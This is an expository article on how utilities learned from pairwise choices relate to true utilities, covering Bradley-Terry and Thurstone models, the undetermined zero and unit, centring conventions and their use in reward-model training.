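# Comparing learned utilities with true utilities: shift, scale and the limits of correlation

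## What is a learned utility, and what is it compared with?

A utility is a number attached to an option so that better options get higher numbers. Economists use utilities to describe what consumers prefer. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a score, the same number is called a reward. Nobody can observe a person's utilities directly, but it is easy to watch people choose, and for about a century statisticians and psychologists have had methods for estimating utilities from choices. A learned utility is an estimate of this kind. The true utility is the one that generated the choices. Researchers rarely know it unless they built the judge that made the choices.

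Comparing learned utilities with the true ones is the obvious way to check whether a method of learning utilities works. The comparison is easy to get wrong because the two lists of numbers usually have different scales.

### Why researchers ask for choices

Utilities are learned from a record of pairwise choices, each listing two options and the winner. For instance, in the user study behind *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), people saw randomly selected pairs of images and chose which image in each pair was more similar to a reference image. They could not declare a tie.

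The main reason to ask people for comparisons instead of scores is that people use numerical scales differently. One judge's 4 is another judge's 3, so an average of ratings mixes up how good the items are with how generous the judges were. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on human judgments of video clips one to two seconds long. They said they used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores.

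In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), fifteen experts, five for each of three categories of Chinese painting, judged 150 paintings on five aspects, once by rating them from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between pairs. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the choices and 0.697 for the ratings. The experts made 45,900 choices and only 3,750 ratings, which could by itself explain the difference, but agreement was still higher for the choices when the researchers equalised the number of judgments.

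Choices between paintings don't by themselves give a painting a score out of five, even if it is chosen over most others. Zhao and colleagues set the scale by using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points. They then converted the choices into scores by two different methods. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.157 on the five-point scale with the fixed points, and by 0.282 without them.

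Choices also reveal small differences that ratings miss. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) examined AI models that grade recorded speech. One model gave a clip nearly the same score after the researchers padded it with silence, but strongly favoured the unpadded version when asked to choose between them. With a second of silence at each end, its preference for the padded clip fell to 0.069, where 0.5 would mean indifference. Other models showed mixed effects or many ties. If a judge favours clips without added silence, a utility learned from its choices will correctly count silence against a clip, because the true utility is whatever drove the choices, whether or not it ought to have done.

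### Two models of a noisy choice

Getting from choices to numbers takes a rule that links utilities to the chance of winning. The most common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. With u(A) and u(B) for the utilities of two options, the rule is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)) / T)).

The S-shaped curve on the right is the logistic function. T is the temperature, which sets how noisy choices are for a given difference in utility. Equal options each win half the time. An option whose utility is higher by T wins 73.1% of the time, by 2T 88.1%, and by 3T 95.3%. Many authors either write β for 1/T or leave the temperature out, which implicitly sets it to 1. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), leaves it out. An option can be almost anything,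 such as a tennis player, a video clip whose utility is the sum of the rewards along it, or a language model's answer to a prompt.

The older of the two standard models comes from psychology. Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions does not always give the same answer. He supposed that each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, following a normal distribution, and that the specimen with the higher impression at that moment wins. In his simplest version, Case V, all specimens fluctuate independently with the same spread s, and

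P(A beats B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (√2 · s)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 is there because the difference between two independent impressions varies more than either one alone. Thurstone ran the formula backwards: take the observed proportion of wins, look up how many standard deviations it corresponds to, multiply by 1.4142, and the answer is the distance between the specimens in units of s. For a win rate of 73.1% that gives a distance of 0.87. Bradley-Terry turns the same win rate into a distance of 1, in units of T. Neither figure is more correct.

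In both models, each option has a utility plus random noise, and the option with the higher total wins. Normally distributed noise gives Thurstone's model, and noise from the Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, gives the Bradley-Terry model. Thurstone wrote that the psychological scale "is at best an artificial construct".

Fitting either model usually means finding the list of utilities that makes the recorded choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For any candidate list, the formula gives a probability for each recorded choice, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole record, assuming the choices are independent. If there are only two options and A won 73 of 100 contests, the Bradley-Terry gap is ln(73/27), or 0.99 temperatures. With more options, a single list has to fit every pair, so the fit is a compromise. The best Bradley-Terry list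 makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number.

Sometimes no list of utilities fits the choices best. As Fang and colleagues explain, if an option beats every opponent it meets, its estimated utility grows without limit, because a higher utility always makes a perfect record more probable. A finite, unique answer exists only if, for every way of splitting the options into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. The usual remedy is to penalize large utilities. A bigger problem is that the fit returns numbers whether or not any utilities underlie the choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from this problem.

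### What the numbers can mean

The kind of scale that numbers are on determines which arithmetic makes sense for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* lays out the classification of scales still in use, which comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens.

An *ordinal* scale gives only the order of items. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not match the step from 8 to 9, and any relabelling that keeps the order would work just as well. An *interval* scale also has meaningful differences. Equal steps in Celsius, for example, are equal increases in temperature, but the zero is arbitrary, so 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C. A *ratio* scale, such as Kelvin or kilograms, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

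To get from one interval scale to another, multiply by a positive number and add a constant:

v = a · u + b, with a greater than 0.

This is a positive affine transformation. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example, with a = 9/5 and b = 32. It turns 30 and 60 into 86 and 140, so their ratio changes from 2 to 1.63. Ratios of differences stay the same. The rise from 30 to 60 °C is three times the rise from 20 to 30 °C, and in Fahrenheit the rises are 54 and 18 degrees, which is also three to one. The multiplier a must be positive because a negative one would reverse the order.

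If we know only which option someone picks when outcomes are certain, the utilities are ordinal, and 0, 1, 2 describes the person as well as 0, 1, 100. Noisy choices give more information, because how often an option wins is evidence of how much higher its utility is. A utility learned with a Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model is therefore normally treated as an interval scale, whose origin and unit have to be chosen. Thurstone suggested using one specimen's value as the origin and its spread as the unit. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) call the scale of their learned reward "arbitrary" and count it as perfectly aligned with the true reward if the two are equal up to an affine transformation.

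### Where a true utility comes from

The cleanest source of true utilities is a simulated judge. The researcher writes down a utility function, lets a program choose according to it, hides the function from the learning method, and then checks what the method recovered. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) does this with artificial annotators who weigh six moral concerns, such as loyalty and equality. Each annotator has known weights and answers 20 comparisons, with the answers drawn from a Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. With so few answers, the estimates can grow without limit, so the fit includes a penalty. The simulated users in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) can be indifferent between close options, and they have a 10% chance of giving the wrong label however far apart the options are. The true utilities are known with certainty in simulations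 like these, but the weak point is realism, since the judges make only the kinds of mistake that the researchers programmed in.

Games and simulated robots come with a built-in score. Christiano and colleagues used human judges as well as an artificial judge that always preferred the clip that earned more reward in the underlying task. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) also starts from a built-in reward, but rescales it until the average preference probability under Bradley-Terry is 0.9. So even a "ground-truth" reward can have a unit the experimenters picked for convenience.

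A built-in score is a judge's true utility only if the judge follows it, and people may not. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, Ibarz and colleagues found that their human judge penalised the character's death while the game score did not. A reward learned from that judge's choices should differ from the score, and calling the difference an estimation error would be a mistake. Ibarz and colleagues put "true" in quotation marks when they introduce the game rewards, which seems right. Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem with their robots, and removed the standard rewards' penalty on large joint torques because nobody can see torques in a video clip.

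Open-ended tasks like answering questions have no built-in score, so researchers sometimes use a large trusted model to provide one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and treated its output as the true utility. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher, and models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters were trained on the labels. This set-up is inexpensive and gives a definite number for every answer. But the gold model is itself a learned utility and has no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues had to shift every model's scores to make the initial language model's answers average 0. They also rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

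### Five options

A small example shows what goes wrong when the scales differ. Five options, A to E, have true utilities of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 points. Simulated judges choose between pairs of them using the Bradley-Terry rule with a temperature of 10 points, so an option 10 points better than the other wins 73.1% of the time, and A beats E about once in 56 comparisons. A maximum-likelihood fit to a finite number of these choices, with the temperature left out and the average utility set to zero, gives the learned utilities below.

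| Option | True utility | Learned utility | True minus learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2.2 | 2.2 |
| B | 10 | −1.0 | 11.0 |
| C | 20 | 0.3 | 19.7 |
| D | 30 | 1.0 | 29.0 |
| E | 40 | 1.9 | 38.1 |

The order is right. The steps between neighbours are a bit uneven (1.2, 1.3, 0.7 and 0.9, where the true steps are all equal) because of chance variation in a finite sample. But the last column appears to show large errors. At face value, the fitted utility is nearly right for the worst option but 38 points too low for the best one, and the average error is 20.

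These errors depend on the choice of zero and unit, not on what was learned. The fit could equally have set A to zero, giving utilities of 0, 1.2, 2.5, 3.2 and 4.1. These predict exactly the same choices, but A's error falls from 2.2 to 0 and E's from 38.1 to 35.9. Similarly, if the true utilities are expressed in tens of points, as 0 to 4, the average error of the original learned utilities falls from 20 to 2, and the choices are again unchanged.

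Subtracting the true utilities from the estimates can make useless estimates look better than good ones. Suppose a method gives every option a utility of 20. Its estimates are off by 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20 points, an average of 12. This is well below the learned list's average error, even though giving every option the same utility doesn't distinguish the best option from the worst.

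## Why do choices not fix the zero point, and what does centring do?

The learned utilities in the five-option example could have their zero at the average or at option A, and they predicted the same choices either way. This holds for any list of utilities. Add a constant c to each one, and for every pair

(u(A) + c) − (u(B) + c) = u(A) − u(B).

The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone formulas use the utilities only through this difference, so every choice probability stays the same.

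Collecting more choices doesn't fix the zero point. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data would determine its value. Choices among n options can identify at most n − 1 independent differences in utility, but not the overall level of the utilities.

The argument requires the constant to add the same amount to both options. Ibarz and colleagues showed their judges pairs of 25-step Atari clips. A clip's utility is the sum of its rewards, so adding c to the reward of every step adds 25c to both clips, which cancels when they are compared. If one clip had 25 steps and the other 20, a difference of 5c would remain, and the choices would contain some information about the zero of the per-step reward.

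### Unconnected groups

Suppose judges compare two poems, A and B, only with each other, and two programs, C and D, only with each other. A beats B in 6 of 10 comparisons, and C beats D in 7 of 10. With the temperature left out, the Bradley-Terry fit puts A's utility above B's by ln(6/4), or 0.41, and C's above D's by ln(7/3), or 0.85. Adding 100 to the utilities of both programs changes neither difference. The data leave two constants undetermined, one for the poems and one for the programs.

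In general there is one free constant for each unconnected group. Draw a dot for each option and a line between any two options that the judges compared. Now take two lists of utilities, u and v, that give the same probability for every compared pair. The logistic function is always increasing, so equal probabilities mean equal differences:

v(A) − v(B) = u(A) − u(B), and therefore v(A) − u(A) = v(B) − u(B).

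So the two lists differ by the same amount at both ends of every line, and therefore by the same amount across a whole connected group. This amount can vary freely from one group to another.

The likelihood has the same property. In a proof by Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, the curvature of the log-likelihood when the utilities move in a direction x is

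−Σ V(i,j) · p(i,j) · (1 − p(i,j)) · (x(i) − x(j))²,

where the sum runs over pairs, V(i,j) is the number of times the judges compared i with j, and p(i,j) is the predicted chance that i wins. This is zero only if x(i) = x(j) for every compared pair. Moving a whole group up or down together is therefore free, and any other change has a cost.

Comparing some poems with programs would join the two groups, but whether the fit then gives a finite answer depends on which items win. Suppose the judges also compare poem B with program C ten times.

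| B against C | Connected | Strongly connected | Estimated lead of B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparisons | No | No | Any number fits equally well |
| B wins 10 of 10 | Yes | No | Grows without limit |
| B wins 9 of 10 | Yes | Yes | 2.20 |

The earlier condition, that each side of any split of the options has beaten the other at least once, is called strong connectedness. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that it is necessary and sufficient for a finite, unique estimate. In the middle row, no option has a perfect record, since A and B have each lost to the other. But the poems as a group have never lost to the programs, and checking the options one by one would miss this.

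Connectedness depends on which pairs the judges see, so extra poem-against-poem comparisons can't supply a missing link. Strong connectedness also depends on the results, and more comparisons of the same kind will usually produce it. If C has a 5% chance of beating B in each comparison, C has a 99.4% chance of winning at least one of a hundred.

Wu and colleagues suggest analysing the groups separately in both cases. That seems right when nobody has compared them, but it wastes information when one group has lost every time. Ten straight losses are good evidence that C is worse than B, even if they don't show by how much. The alternatives are to add the usual penalty on large utilities or to use a prior distribution over them, as Fang and colleagues describe. Either gives a finite answer, but when nobody has compared the groups, the gap between them comes entirely from the penalty or the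 prior. The usual penalty, on the sum of squared utilities, is smallest when each group averages zero. So even though no judge compared a poem with a program, the fit will give the average poem and the average program the same utility.

### Every prompt has its own constant

Language models are mostly in the same position as the poems and programs. InstructGPT is a well-known example of a language model trained on people's choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how its developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples, trained a reward model on people's comparisons of outputs, and then used reinforcement learning to increase the reward for the fine-tuned model's outputs.

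Write r(x, y) for the reward of an answer y to a prompt x. Annotators normally choose between two answers to the same prompt. So we can take any function c of the prompt and set

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x),

and r′ predicts exactly the same choices as r. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition, with a proof that consists of subtracting one reward from the other. A dataset with 50,000 prompts leaves 50,000 constants free.

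The comparisons are even sparser than this suggests. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. They contrast this with a public leaderboard on which people had cast more than 1.7 million votes between 130 language models. If every answer had a separate utility, each compared pair would be an unconnected group with its own constant. Ford's condition would also fail in every group, because a single comparison has only one winner.

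Reward models avoid this problem by scoring all answers with one function of their features, so a choice between two answers about cooking can affect the scores of answers about chemistry. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and some smoothness assumptions, a neural reward model converges to the true reward up to "an additive constant". But they bound the error in the difference between two answers' rewards. If annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, their choices provide information only about differences within each prompt. Showing that the same constant applies to every prompt then requires a further assumption that links the prompts.

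Pukdee and colleagues extend the idea of connectedness to such models. They measure how much two candidate reward functions disagree about the compared pairs, relative to how much the functions disagree about answers in the test set. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio for any two candidates. A low value means that two reward functions can agree on nearly all the training comparisons and still rank test answers differently. For a plain list of options, connectivity reduces to the Fiedler value, a standard measure in graph theory that is zero if the graph is unconnected.

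They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on data from UltraFeedback, one of the four. The two datasets with the lowest connectivity, which both emphasise safety, gave accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. SHP had the highest connectivity and gave 78.4%. UltraFeedback had lower connectivity than SHP but larger gaps between rewards, and gave 82.2%. The pattern is plausible, though it rests on only four datasets. The measure counts only disagreements among answers to the same prompt, so even a high value is no evidence about c(x).

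### Where a network's offsets come from

A trained reward model still returns a definite number for every answer, so it has a definite offset for every prompt. Part of the offset is easy to see in the last layer, which *BiasReducer* (2026) writes as

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b.

Here h is the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Because b cancels in every comparison, changing it does not change the training loss. So b stays at its starting value unless something other than the comparisons moves it, such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's parameters.

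The part that varies between prompts comes from h. Suppose one feature in h is the length of the answer, and longer answers tend to win. The network will learn a positive weight on length, so answers to prompts that call for long answers will all get high scores. The choices support this weight for comparing answers to the same prompt, but applying it across prompts is an assumption built into the architecture. The random starting weights and how long the network is trained also affect the offsets, and the loss doesn't correct for any of these effects.

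The offsets can be large. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) estimated the share of variation in reward scores that lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. The share was between 0.34 and 0.64 for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and about zero for human ratings on the same prompts. These offsets also affect any correlation that pools answers to different prompts.

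Free constants can't be the whole explanation, because three of the six models learned from ratings, and a model trained to match ratings loses accuracy if its offset is wrong. The answers also contribute, since the scores still clustered substantially by the original prompt when the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction.

The offsets carry some information about answer quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took answers to 378 prompts in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% that each of six reward models scored highest. Those answers had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Then they subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt, generated by two language models, and selected the top 30% again. The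 subtraction doesn't change the ranking of answers to each prompt, but the average rating of the selected answers fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Some prompts in HelpSteer have better answers than others, and the raw scores had partly captured this.

Offsets can be learned from ratings, which carry information about level as well as order. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise matched models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. At the larger of two sizes, 1.7 billion parameters, the model with this target chose answers that people had rated 0.118 points higher than those chosen by the model without it. It was slightly worse at ranking answers to the same prompt (75.3% of pairs correct, against 76.1%), so the other model would have looked better on a test of within-prompt accuracy alone.

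Another option is to have annotators compare answers to different prompts, which would connect the prompts. Connecting m prompts takes at least m − 1 such comparisons. Sun and colleagues recommend them for a different reason, which is that answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators should make fewer mistakes. But people may not judge these pairs as intended. Someone choosing between a limerick and a sorting routine might be choosing the request they prefer rather than the better answer.

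### Choosing a zero

Since choices leave the zero open, the researcher has to pick one. Centring means subtracting a constant from all the utilities to put the zero in the chosen place. There are three common conventions:

- The utilities sum to zero, so zero is the average option on the list. Adding a very bad option to the list raises the utilities of all the others.
- One reference option has a utility of zero. This is convenient if there is a natural baseline, such as doing nothing.
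- The average is zero over a reference distribution, meaning a set of options weighted by how often they occur. Gao and colleagues, for example, used the initial language model's answers.

The learned utilities of the five options already sum to zero. If the reference distribution is half D and half E, whose learned utilities are 1.0 and 1.9, the zero point moves to their mean, 1.45. D's utility becomes −0.45 and E's becomes 0.45, and the gap between them is still 0.9.

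All three conventions set a weighted sum of the utilities to zero. Wu and colleagues show that any weights work as long as they don't add up to zero. For example, weights of 1 on A and −1 on B would force A and B to be equal but leave the overall level free. Each unconnected group needs its own condition. Some software instead makes the strengths, exp(u), sum to 1. This puts the zero somewhere else, so estimates from two packages may need re-centring before comparison.

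The same goes for true utilities. In the five-option example, centring the true utilities on their average turns them into −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20. The error for C, the middle option, falls from 19.7 to 0.3. A and E are still off by about 18, because the units don't match yet.

A change of convention never changes an estimated difference, but it does change the standard errors of single utilities, that is, the typical size of their sampling errors. Consider three options, X, Y and Z. X and Y met 100 times and won 50 each, while Y and Z met only four times and won two each. For an evenly matched pair with n comparisons, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of 2/√n for the gap, which is 0.2 for X and Y and 1.0 for Y and Z. The single utilities then have these standard errors:

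| Convention | X | Y | Z | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z at zero | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Y at zero | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Sum to zero | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

Fixing Z at zero moves the uncertainty about Z into the other two. Wu and colleagues found this in a March 2020 survey, in which 52 members of a university department voted on 21 online activities. The software used the first activity in the data, "Virtual Meeting", as the reference. That activity appeared in only 8 of the 750 comparisons, and every other activity had a very wide confidence interval. When the researchers instead made the utilities sum to zero, the interval for "Virtual Meeting" was wide and most of the others were narrow.

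They also prove that the sum-to-zero convention gives the lowest total variance (the sum of the squared standard errors), and recommend it for that reason. This is good advice for plotting single utilities. But the relevant figure for deciding whether X is better than Y is the standard error of the difference, which is 0.20 in every row.

### Centring during training

Early work on learning from human feedback normalised the whole reward at once. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled their learned rewards to have zero mean and a constant standard deviation, noting that the position of the rewards was "underdetermined by our learning problem". They trained several reward models and normalised each one before averaging. Without normalisation, different zeros would only have shifted the average, but a model with a larger unit would have dominated it. Ibarz and colleagues repeated the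 normalisation every 100,000 steps, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. They chose 0.05 by experiment because reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of the reward.

Later systems often use a separate zero for each prompt. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper on image generators, keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) collects baseline answers in advance and defines the reward relative to them. Based on the judgments of human annotators, it reports an improvement of about 20% over PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

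GRPO, a more recent algorithm, builds the centring into each training step. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) uses it to train robots. In its version, the program makes a group of attempts, and the score of attempt i becomes

(R(i) − μ) / (σ + ε),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If all the attempts in a group answer the same prompt, c(x) appears in both R(i) and μ and cancels exactly. The training then doesn't depend on the prompt's offset at all.

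Overall centring is still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists subtracting a running mean among its remedies for the weaknesses of Bradley-Terry reward models, but a single running mean removes only the part of the offset that all prompts share. TRL, an open-source training library, has an optional setting that penalises the square of r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂) for each pair of answers during reward-model training. This pushes the average score of every pair towards zero, and so supplies a value for c(x), which the choices do not. It also pushes the model towards rating the average answer to every prompt as equally good, which would have been wrong for HelpSteer.

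## When do choices fix the unit of the scale?

After centring, the learned utilities of the five options range from −2.2 to 1.9 and the true ones from −20 to 20, so adding a constant cannot make them match.

Papers on reward models often state that choices determine utilities up to an additive constant. Sun and colleagues did so, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) says the same of the Bradley-Terry model. Taken literally, this means that choices fix the unit of the scale and leave only its zero undetermined. That is correct, but the utilities are then measured in units of the judges' noise.

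### Utility and temperature

Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the utilities gives

(u(A) − u(B)) / T = ln(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the chance that A beats B. Unlimited data would determine the right-hand side. The left-hand side is a ratio, so multiplying every utility and the temperature by the same positive number changes no probability. Judges with utilities from 0 to 40 points and a temperature of 10 make the same choices as judges with utilities from 0 to 4,000 and a temperature of 1,000.

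Setting T to 1 means measuring utility differences in units of the temperature. In these units, the five true utilities are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the learned ones, with A set to zero, match them well at 0, 1.2, 2.5, 3.2 and 4.1. But the true utilities were originally in points, and the recorded choices don't determine how many points T equals.

This matters most when comparing two fits. Suppose a second panel of judges has the same utilities but is more careful, with a temperature of 5 points. Its learned utilities will be spread twice as widely. Someone who sees only the choices can't tell whether the second panel cares more about the differences or just judges more consistently.

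Thurstone's model has the same freedom, with the spread s in place of T. Fang and colleagues prove that when every answer has its own average utility and its own spread, multiplying all of these by one positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) gives each prompt its own noise scale. Choices then determine only the reward gap divided by that prompt's noise scale, so every prompt can have its own unit as well as its own constant.

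If the shape of the noise is known, choices fix all the differences up to the single number T, so they also fix the ratios between differences. These ratios depend on the shape. Win rates of 73.1% and 95.3% correspond to gaps of 1 and 3 under Bradley-Terry, but under Thurstone's model the second gap is only 2.71 times the first. Data can show which shape is right, but it takes many comparisons. If A beats B and B beats C 73.1% of the time each, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 88.1% of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 89.1%. It would take about 4,000 comparisons of A with C for this difference to be twice the standard error, even if the other two rates were known exactly.

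### When the link between utility and choice is unknown

A weaker assumption is that the chance of winning rises with the utility difference according to some unknown rule. In symbols,

P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d),

where P(a, b) is the chance that a beats b. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, used this as their definition of a utility function. It says nothing about logistic or normal curves, yet it can be enough to fix the spacing. Suppose a beats c exactly as often as c beats b. Then the two gaps are equal and c lies halfway between a and b, whatever the rule. Finding the midpoint of each half gives the quarter points, and so on. The researcher sets a to 1 and b to 0, and the choices supply the numbers in between.

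The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1958 that such a utility function exists under two conditions, which Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, sets out:

- *The quadruple condition.* P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d). This follows from the definition, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) rearranges to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d).
- *Solvability.* Pick any probability strictly between 0 and 1. If a beats b at least that often and beats c at most that often, there is some option that a beats exactly that often.

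Davidson and Marschak add that the utility is then unique up to a positive affine transformation. Economists call such a utility cardinal. It is measured on an interval scale, so the relative sizes of utility differences are fixed but the unit is arbitrary.

Solvability requires a rich set of options. Sums of money come close to meeting this requirement because they can vary by a cent, but a set of five poems does not. Davidson and Marschak consider a set of only three options, in which a beats c most often, a beats b less often, and b beats c less often still, though more than half the time. If a is set at 1 and c at 0, b can be anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Each further option adds inequalities and narrows the range, but a finite list usually still leaves a range of possible values.

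Choices can also be consistent in the usual sense and still fail the quadruple condition. Ryan gives an example in which the win rate rises with the utility gap until it reaches 75% and then stays there. These choices meet the usual standard, because if a beats b at least half the time and b beats c more than half the time, then a beats c at least as often as a beats b or b beats c. But two options can both beat a third 75% of the time even though one of the two is better, so equal win rates no longer mean equal utility gaps and the theorem doesn't apply.

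*Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) gives two reasons to doubt that the result measures how strongly people prefer things. First, the spacing depends on the decision to represent choices by differences. If we replace u with v = exp(u), the same choices satisfy P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when v(a)/v(b) ≥ v(c)/v(d). But v is not a positive affine transformation of u, so the utility is cardinal only given the decision to use differences.

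The second doubt comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, slightly favouring the pony, and between the pony and a better bicycle, slightly favouring the bicycle. But he never hesitates to choose the better bicycle over the ordinary one. If "slightly" means 55%, Bradley-Terry predicts that he makes that choice only 60% of the time. He is nearly certain because the bicycles are easy to compare, not because he wants one much more than the other. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that choice frequencies don't measure differences in preference at all. That is a fair warning about people, but it is too strong for a simulated judge whose choices depend on utility differences by construction.

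### Choices without noise

Davidson and Marschak cite an adage from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. It holds that differences which people notice equally often are equal, "unless noticed always or never". The exception matters for utilities too, because almost anyone will always take six cents over five and a fortune over nothing. If equal choice rates always meant equal differences in utility, the extra cent would be worth as much as the fortune.

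When every win rate is 0 or 1, choices from a plain list of options determine only their order. A Bradley-Terry fit to these choices still returns numbers with definite spacing. If the utilities are in the right order, doubling them moves the better option's predicted win rate closer to 1 in every pair, which makes the recorded choices more probable. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as the differences grow without limit. Ford's condition fails here because the best option never loses. In practice, either a penalty on large utilities stops the growth or training ends. The penalty or stopping point then determines the size of the numbers and affects their spacing.

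The table shows three fits to the five options, with the average utility set to zero. The first two use one noise-free comparison of each pair and a penalty equal to the stated number times the sum of squared utilities. The third uses unlimited comparisons, divided equally among the pairs, in which the judges pick the worse option 10% of the time, however far apart the two options are.

| Choices | Penalty | A | B | C | D | E |
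|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.05 | −2.7 | −1.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| No errors | 0.005 | −5.5 | −2.6 | 0 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| 10% errors for every pair | None | −2.1 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

All three make the options look roughly evenly spaced, but they would be exactly the same even if E were worth 1,000 points. The even spacing comes from the design, in which each pair of options appears equally often. The second fit has twice the spread of the first only because its penalty is ten times smaller.

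The third row shows that noise helps only if it varies with the size of the gap. Flat noise makes the estimates finite, so the data can seem to have determined them, but it provides no more information about spacing than no noise at all.

An experiment posted on an online forum produced the same pattern with a neural network. The network learned from noise-free comparisons between the items on an ordered list. After 20,000 training steps it predicted the comparisons almost perfectly, and its utilities rose by roughly equal amounts from each item to the next. The comparisons were compatible with any spacing, so these equal steps don't show that the true utilities were equally spaced. When the experimenter made 10% of the choices at random, the network still recovered the order.

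Noise-free labels are common in research. The gold model of Gao and colleagues and the artificial judge of Christiano and colleagues both produced them. Researchers can also remove the noise from real judgments before fitting a model. Fang and colleagues note that the standard practice with several annotators is to reduce their votes to one majority label, which makes a 6–4 split look the same as a 10–0 split. Keeping the proportions would preserve the information about spacing.

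If the options have a known structure, choices can reveal some of the spacing between their utilities. Suppose the utility of a video clip is the sum of the rewards along it. If a noise-free judge prefers a clip with one jewel to a clip with three coins, then a jewel is worth more than three coins. Enough choices of this kind fix the ratio between the two rewards, but not their unit.

### How the fit changes the spread

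Finite data distort the spread even when the model is right and the noise is informative. Suppose A's true lead over B is two temperatures, and judges compare them ten times. A has a 28% chance of winning all ten, which would make the estimated lead infinite. With a hundred comparisons this almost never happens, but the average estimate is still slightly too high, at about 2.04. This is because the curve that turns win rates into utilities gets steeper towards 100%, so a few extra wins raise the estimate more than the same number of extra losses lower it.

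Restrictions on the size of the utilities have the opposite effect. Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019), in *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated five comparisons of every pair among 25 items with true utilities evenly spaced from −1 to 1. They estimated the utilities by maximum likelihood, restricting the estimates to between −1 and 1. Over 5,000 repetitions, the estimates for the best items were too low on average and those for the worst were too high, because the estimate for an item whose true utility is 1, for example, can be too low but not too high.

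Their remedy is to allow a wider range than the true utilities occupy, such as −2 to 2. This greatly reduced the largest bias in the simulation. In theory, with d items and k comparisons of each pair, the worst bias shrinks no faster than 1/√(dk) under the original limits, but at nearly 1/(dk) under wider ones. The mean squared error shrinks as 1/k in both cases. The remedy requires some idea of the true range in advance, and removing the limits would bring back the infinite estimates. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier work on logistic regression without limits found the reverse bias, with large coefficients overestimated.

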